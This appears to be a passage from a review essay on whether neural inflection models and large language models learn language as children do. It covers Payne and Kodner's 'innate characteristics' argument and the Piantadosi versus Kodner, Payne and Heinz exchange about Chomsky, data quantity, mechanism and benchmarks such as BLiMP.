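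A child's vocabulary is closer in size to the small data sets than to the large ones, so the large drops that Goldman and colleagues found on the small sets remain relevant to language acquisition. It is still unclear why the *Reality Check* found almost no effect. Payne and Kodner suggest that a familiar lemma may help only when the features are familiar too, but they have not yet tested this.

### Are the failings "innate"?

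Payne and Kodner (2025) build a general argument on results like these in *Some innate characteristics of neural network models of morphological inflection*, which *Linguistics Vanguard* published online in September 2025 and in print in May 2026. They begin with three criticisms from the past tense debate: networks have trouble generalizing when they see only a few forms of each word, they over-irregularize, and they don't develop as children do. Recent networks are far more accurate, but Payne and Kodner find the same three faults in them. They conclude that the faults are "innate" to neural inflection models as a class, and that a more accurate network is not necessarily more human-like.

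On a poster of their argument, Payne and Kodner also cite Corkery and colleagues, who found in 2019 that Kirov and Cotterell's network produced forms like *thun* as the past tense of *thin* more often than people do. In the same year, Gorman and colleagues tested two other networks on 12 languages and found "silly" errors, of the same kind as the notorious *membled* for *mailed*, in 11 of the languages.

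Kirov and Cotterell had made the opposite case in 2018. They pointed out that modern recurrent networks, which process a word one symbol at a time, solve the past tense task almost perfectly, whereas the 1986 network generalized badly. They set aside the old question of whether networks use rules, because they considered any system that picks up systematic patterns to be rule-governed. According to Payne's summary, their network learned several types of inflection at once, and most of its errors were overregularizations.

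Payne does not dispute the accuracy but objects to the training data, which contained more than 3,500 verbs in all their forms. Payne estimates that a learner would have to encounter more than 15,000 verbs before hearing that many in all their forms. Kirov and Cotterell also reported U-shaped learning, but Kodner and colleagues say that the accuracy merely oscillated during training, which nobody has reported in children. Corkery and colleagues found that the network's agreement with human judgments changed considerably with its random starting values. Kirov and Cotterell therefore have a good case that networks can learn the patterns, but a much weaker one that they learn them as children do.

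The faults have persisted, but this alone doesn't show that they are innate. One reason to think they are is that the networks span more than 30 years and differ greatly in design, so no single design can be to blame. But their developers were mostly trying to raise accuracy, and if few people have tried to make networks err like children, it isn't surprising that networks don't. The networks were also all trained to reproduce correct forms from pairs of lemmas and forms, so the faults could come from this training method rather than from neural networks as such. To find out, someone would have to train the same networks in other ways.

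The evidence for the three faults is also uneven. Over-irregularization is the best supported, since several groups have found it in different architectures. Fewer experiments have shown the lack of regression, and the German results show that a network can follow a child's order of learning fairly well. Trouble with sparse data varies most between networks, so it is hard to call it a property of the whole class. The transformer handled new feature sets in Swahili, and DeepSpin lost little accuracy on new lemmas even with the smallest training sets in Payne and Kodner's 36-language study.

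Later studies have added cases but haven't settled the question. In *Evaluating learning trajectories of neural morphology acquisition models*, Kodner, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) extended the three-language study in the same journal and added Kirov and Cotterell's network to the statistical analysis. They again called for better data and for comparison with children's development. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025) examines an irregular pattern in Spanish verbs, in which the *I* form of the present tense shares its stem with the whole present subjunctive, as in *digo* ("I say") and *diga*. The contrast in the title fits the second fault Payne and Kodner identified, but the study is again about transformers rather than a new type of network.

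Payne and colleagues themselves tested four systems dating from 2018 to 2022: two recurrent networks, a transformer and a transducer. All are small networks built only to inflect words. They learn from lists of inflected words, presented letter by letter or sound by sound, rather than from sentences. LLMs learn mainly by predicting the next word in text, where enormous numbers of inflected words appear in context. These experiments therefore don't show whether LLMs make the same errors.

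## The argument that language models do not replace linguistics

Payne's experiments with small inflection networks bear only indirectly on the larger dispute about what LLMs mean for the study of language. Generative linguistics, the tradition Noam Chomsky began, explains languages by explicit grammars and by the human capacity to acquire them. Many generative linguists believe part of this capacity is innate and specific to language, and call that part Universal Grammar. In 2023 Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist at UC Berkeley, posted a preprint arguing that LLMs had refuted Chomsky's approach. Kodner, Payne and Heinz replied that August.

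### Piantadosi's claim

An LLM begins with no grammar and adjusts its parameters whenever it predicts the next word wrongly. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, Piantadosi (2024) argues that this is enough to learn structures that generative linguists had thought unlearnable without innate principles. One test is to turn "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" into a yes-or-no question. A speaker has to move the second *is* to the front, not the first. Generative linguists took children's success with such questions as evidence that they are predisposed to build hierarchical phrases. ChatGPT also chose the right *is*, though nobody had built hierarchy into it. Piantadosi concludes that the innate principles are unnecessary, and wrote in the preprint that LLMs undermine "virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language".

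Piantadosi also maintains that a trained LLM is itself a theory of language, and explains this with an example from physics. A physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance r or with its square could write

F = α · (1/r) + (1 − α) · (1/r²)

and fit α to measurements. A value near 0 supports the second law and a value near 1 the first, so fitting the parameter amounts to comparing theories. Training an LLM fits billions of parameters, and on this view it searches an enormous space of possible theories. A version of GPT-2, an early LLM, scored nearly 90 percent on SyntaxGym, a collection of grammatical tests. As far as Piantadosi could tell, no generative linguist had entered a grammar for comparison.

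### How much data a learner needs

In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) begin by comparing how much language children and language models learn from. Children hear at most about ten million words a year, and by age three their sentences mostly follow the grammar of their community. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 10,000 times what a three-year-old has heard. A model trained on that much data can't refute the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which holds that children hear too little to learn their grammar unless they are predisposed to generalize in certain ways.

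The reply then turns to computational learning theory, where a learning problem specifies which patterns the learner must be able to acquire, what kinds of data it gets, and how much time and memory it may use. Tightening one of these requirements means relaxing another. No algorithm can learn every computable pattern from arbitrary representative data with feasible resources. A child who learns quickly from little data must therefore be searching a restricted set of grammars.

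Piantadosi had cited a proof by Chater and Vitányi that an ideal learner can acquire any computable language from examples alone. Kodner and colleagues reply that this learner only has to succeed on data generated by a computable random process, and that it makes calculations no computer can carry out. They also deny that neural networks are blank slates. Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained several kinds of network on a few examples that fitted both a hierarchical rule and a linear one. Transformers inferred the hierarchical rule and convolutional networks the linear one, a difference that must have come from their design because the data were the same.

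In a postscript from the summer of 2023, Piantadosi accepts that every learner has some biases, but denies that a large space of hypotheses always requires a lot of data. Each bit of information can eliminate half of the remaining hypotheses, so in the ideal case 20 bits are enough to pick out one hypothesis from a million.

Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, question whether a learner has to be restricted. Networks with too many parameters can memorize their training data and do badly on new data, but in still larger networks the error on new data falls again, a pattern known as double descent. Statisticians used to expect the error to stay high. These larger networks can represent a huge range of hypotheses, but their training favors simple ones. Futrell and Mahowald agree that learning requires a bias, but they think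 it can be a soft preference that doesn't rule out any grammar.

The theorems also don't show that the bias must be specific to language. Kodner and colleagues ask how the biases that Piantadosi would build into future networks differ from some form of Universal Grammar. Piantadosi rightly answers that Universal Grammar was supposed to be innate, specific to language and roughly of the form Chomsky described, and that a better network architecture need not fit that description. Even Payne's own models don't clearly support a language-specific bias, because Futrell and Mahowald cite work she co-wrote when they list the Tolerance Principle among the general-purpose principles that might explain how children learn so fast.

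The reply therefore shows that children need biases, but not that they need a Universal Grammar in the narrow sense. No one has shown that general biases are enough, either. Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that LLMs still need orders of magnitude more data than children, and that building syntactic trees into networks has narrowed the gap only slightly.

### Training on a child's share of data

Piantadosi predicted that methods for training on very small datasets would "inevitably improve". Kodner and colleagues thought this unlikely because engineers are rewarded for performance, which had come from scale. The largest models had grown from 94 million parameters to 175 billion in a few years. Kodner and colleagues expected small-data training to stay marginal without a "paradigm shift".

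They had in mind efforts such as the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on no more than 100 million words, about as many as a ten-year-old has heard. They consider even this limit too high, because English-speaking children use inflection, agreement and many major sentence structures by age three or four, after hearing about a third as many words.

Their forecast about industry has held up so far, since the leading commercial models still depend on enormous datasets. Small-data training has at least become a lasting research topic, and the BabyLM organizers repeated the challenge in 2024 and 2025. However, what companies choose to build is weak evidence of what networks can learn. Piantadosi suggests that most of the data teaches models about meaning and the world, and cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that 10 to 100 million words are enough to learn most syntactic features.

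It is difficult to know what a small model has learned. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, including Yang and Kodner, examined BabyBERTa, a small transformer trained on about five million words of child-directed speech. They compared it with very simple models that counted five-item sequences of words, or of parts of speech, in the same material. On Zorro, a grammar test with a simple vocabulary, BabyBERTa averaged 79 percent and the word-counting model 63 percent. But on 11 of Zorro's 23 sentence types, at least one of the counting models beat BabyBERTa.

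The group also tested sentences from a syntax textbook and a linguistics journal. A model based on three-word sequences did about as well on these as BabyBERTa, but that model had learned from 100 million words, so the comparison was hardly fair to BabyBERTa. The Zorro result is more of a problem for Piantadosi's optimism, because it shows that a respectable average score can include many items that require no grammar.

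### Equal performance and equal mechanism

Kodner and colleagues next argue that even a model that performed exactly like a person might work differently. They borrow an example from Guest and Martin, in which two clocks look alike and keep the same time, but one is digital and the other analog. Someone who has opened only the digital clock can't conclude that the other is digital too. Airplanes and birds both fly, but only airplanes burn jet fuel. In a public discussion, the philosopher Rosa Cao gave Piantadosi the similar example of two students who get the same mark, one by understanding the material and the other by cheating.

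LLMs also appear to work differently from human brains internally. They learn by backpropagation, which sends error signals backward through the network to adjust its connections, and neuroscientists doubt that brains do this. GPT-3 could also draw on an exact record of about 2,000 preceding tokens, far more than human working memory can hold.

Kodner and colleagues consider a model's failures more informative than its successes, because a success may come from a shortcut. A failure shows that the particular model, trained in that particular way, is not a good model of human cognition. Children's characteristic errors matter for the same reason. They concede that one failure can't rule out neural networks as a class.

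Other critics made a similar point, and Piantadosi replies that science rarely proceeds by deduction. If the equations of thermodynamics predict how a steam engine behaves, they become more credible, even though another theory could have made the same predictions. Futrell and Mahowald add a principle from Cao and Daniel Yamins that different systems should converge on similar solutions to a hard problem. Easy problems, such as sorting a list of numbers, have many solutions, but a hard one with many competing demands probably has few. Vision research provides an example of this convergence. Engineers built a network to recognize objects, and its successive layers resembled stages of visual processing in the primate brain.

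This weakens the clock analogy, since keeping time is an easy problem and using language is a hard one. But the principle only gives a reason to look for shared mechanisms, and Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that the evidence from the brain is less clear for language than for vision. They also separate two questions that the analogies combine, how a network represents grammar and how it learned that grammar. A network might represent grammar somewhat as people do even if it learned it in a very different way. Payne studies learning, so the second question is the important one for her research.

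### Prediction and explanation

The reply's third argument is that LLMs predict language without explaining it. Ptolemy's astronomy put the Earth at the center and added circles upon circles until it fitted the planets' movements. At first it fitted them better than Copernicus's theory did, but Copernicus was closer to the truth. Kodner and colleagues also mention the three-body problem, for which physics has no general formula. Neural networks can predict how three bodies will move, but no one proposes to replace mechanics with the networks. They also point out that the physicist in Piantadosi's gravity example already had both laws before fitting α, so the fitting chose between theories but didn't produce them.

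Piantadosi agrees that nobody fully understands how LLMs produce grammatical sentences, but doubts that every good theory has to be easy to grasp, since language might be like the stock market, whose movements result from too many interactions for a simple account. He also thinks generative explanations explain less than they seem to, since no one can say how the brain or the genome encodes a principle of grammar. This is a reasonable complaint about generative linguistics, but it does not show that an LLM explains language.

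Kodner and colleagues also have a practical objection. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's architecture or training data, and companies keep changing their products, so other researchers can't repeat an experiment or look inside the model. This problem is specific to particular companies, since researchers can study LLMs whose parameters are public. However, Kodner and colleagues note that even developers who call their models open often withhold the training data. Without that data, it is hard to tell whether a model has generalized or has seen something similar before.

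Research on how networks work internally has also advanced since the reply. Futrell and Mahowald call the "black box" description overstated, because researchers can now change parts of a network and observe how its output changes. Researchers have used this method to find, for example, the parts responsible for subject-verb agreement. Some of the findings are relevant to linguistic theory. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that the model BERT represents being a subject as a matter of degree, with the subjects of passive verbs less subject-like than those of active verbs that have an object.

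Such work makes it harder to say that LLMs have no value as explanations. But the explanation comes from the researchers' analysis, and in this case they needed the concept of a subject to recognize what they had found. Futrell and Mahowald draw a similar conclusion. They compare describing language purely in terms of network connections to predicting people's movements from atomic physics, without mentioning what anyone wants or believes. The description might be accurate, but it would be hopelessly cumbersome.

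### Testing for grammar

Finally, Kodner and colleagues argue that nobody can test whether an LLM knows grammar without a theory of what there is to know. Their main example is BLiMP, a widely used test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, and a model gets the pair right if it gives that sentence the higher probability. BLiMP is also part of the BabyLM tests.

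Six of the sets test subject-verb agreement. In English the verb agrees with the subject even when other words come between them, so passing is supposed to show that a model represents the structure of the sentence. But in four of the six sets the subject is right next to the verb, as in "Most legislatures haven't disliked children." A model can pass these by learning which pairs of neighboring words are common.

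The other two sets put a second noun between the subject and the verb, as in "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes." Here *senators* is closer to the verb, but *niece* determines its form. The subject is still always the first noun in the sentence, so a model that followed the rule "agree with the leftmost noun" would get every item right in all six sets without representing any structure. That rule fails in English sentences such as "The senators' niece has left", where the leftmost noun is *senators* and the rule wrongly gives *have*. A linguist who knows that agreement depends on structure would include sentences like this one.

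Other parts of BLiMP have similar faults. GPT-2 scored 100 percent on one set about reflexive pronouns such as *herself*, but the leftmost-noun rule would also score 100 percent. In another set, 13 of the supposedly correct sentences are identical to the incorrect ones.

As the reply itself says, this doesn't mean that LLMs use the shortcuts. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues report that a model based on five-word sequences was nearly as accurate as the neural models when the subject and verb were adjacent, but fell far below chance when another noun came between them. The neural models did much better on those items, so they had learned some long-distance pattern, which could be either the structure or the leftmost-noun rule.

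Better-designed experiments can narrow down which rule a network has learned. Ahuja and colleagues trained networks on text in which the subject always stood next to its verb, then tested them on sentences like "The key to the cabinets is on the table." The networks correctly preferred *is* to *are*. Futrell and Mahowald take this as evidence that networks can learn the structure without training on examples that separate subject and verb. The result counts against a rule based on the nearest noun, but a rule based on the leftmost noun would also produce *is* in this example.

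Kodner and colleagues also use Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but makes no sense. Piantadosi had asked ChatGPT for ten more like it and received sentences such as "Blue glittery unicorns jump excitedly". Kodner and colleagues object that this is only unusual, since a unicorn could be blue and glittery, and that ChatGPT had missed the distinction between grammar and meaning. Piantadosi was impressed that ChatGPT had kept the syntactic form, and remarked that no critic had checked whether people would do any better with the same request. Without that comparison, the example is weak evidence for either side.

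The argument that a theory is needed is the most secure of the four, but it supports linguistics in general more than Chomsky's approach in particular. Linguists of many schools recognize subjects and agreement. Piantadosi accepts that generative linguists discovered important types of sentence that any theory must explain, and disputes only the explanations they gave. Kodner and colleagues partly allow for this limit on the argument by defending generative linguistics "broadly construed".

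### Later positions

In their reply, Kodner and colleagues call the abilities of LLMs "astounding" and expect the technology to progress further. They were judging systems of the GPT-4 generation, and some of their evidence, such as ChatGPT's answers and the scores of older networks, is of little use for assessing current models. They anticipated this when they wrote that the numbers were likely to go up. Their points about the amount of data and about inferring mechanism from performance don't depend on any particular model's scores.

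Piantadosi agrees with the title of the reply that linguistics will thrive, if it takes in ideas from other fields. Futrell and Mahowald say that it is already thriving, partly because of LLMs. In an article that *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published in 2026 with commentaries and a response, they reject both the view that LLMs are irrelevant to linguistics and the view that LLMs make it obsolete. They argue that linguistic structure is real, but think the success of LLMs favors theories in which grammar is a matter of degree and emerges from use. Most of the reply is compatible with their position, and the main disagreement is about how much LLMs can reveal about people.

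The dispute also led to an exchange in the *Italian Journal of Linguistics* in 2025. Cristiano Chesi, a generative linguist, warned that the field had to become more rigorous to survive. In *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success*, Hao (2025) responded that the crisis has little to do with rigor and reflects the limited social ambitions of generative linguists. Hao's account could help explain why LLM research has become so influential, but it leaves open whether children have a Universal Grammar. Chesi (2025) closed the exchange by writing that the success of LLMs does not refute the generative paradigm, and that most respondents agreed. Chesi still wants generative linguists to adopt computational and experimental tools.

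In her 2025 talk for teenagers, Payne discussed whether neural networks are good models of how people learn and use language, a narrower question than the one the reply addressed. She again relied on the evidence from children.
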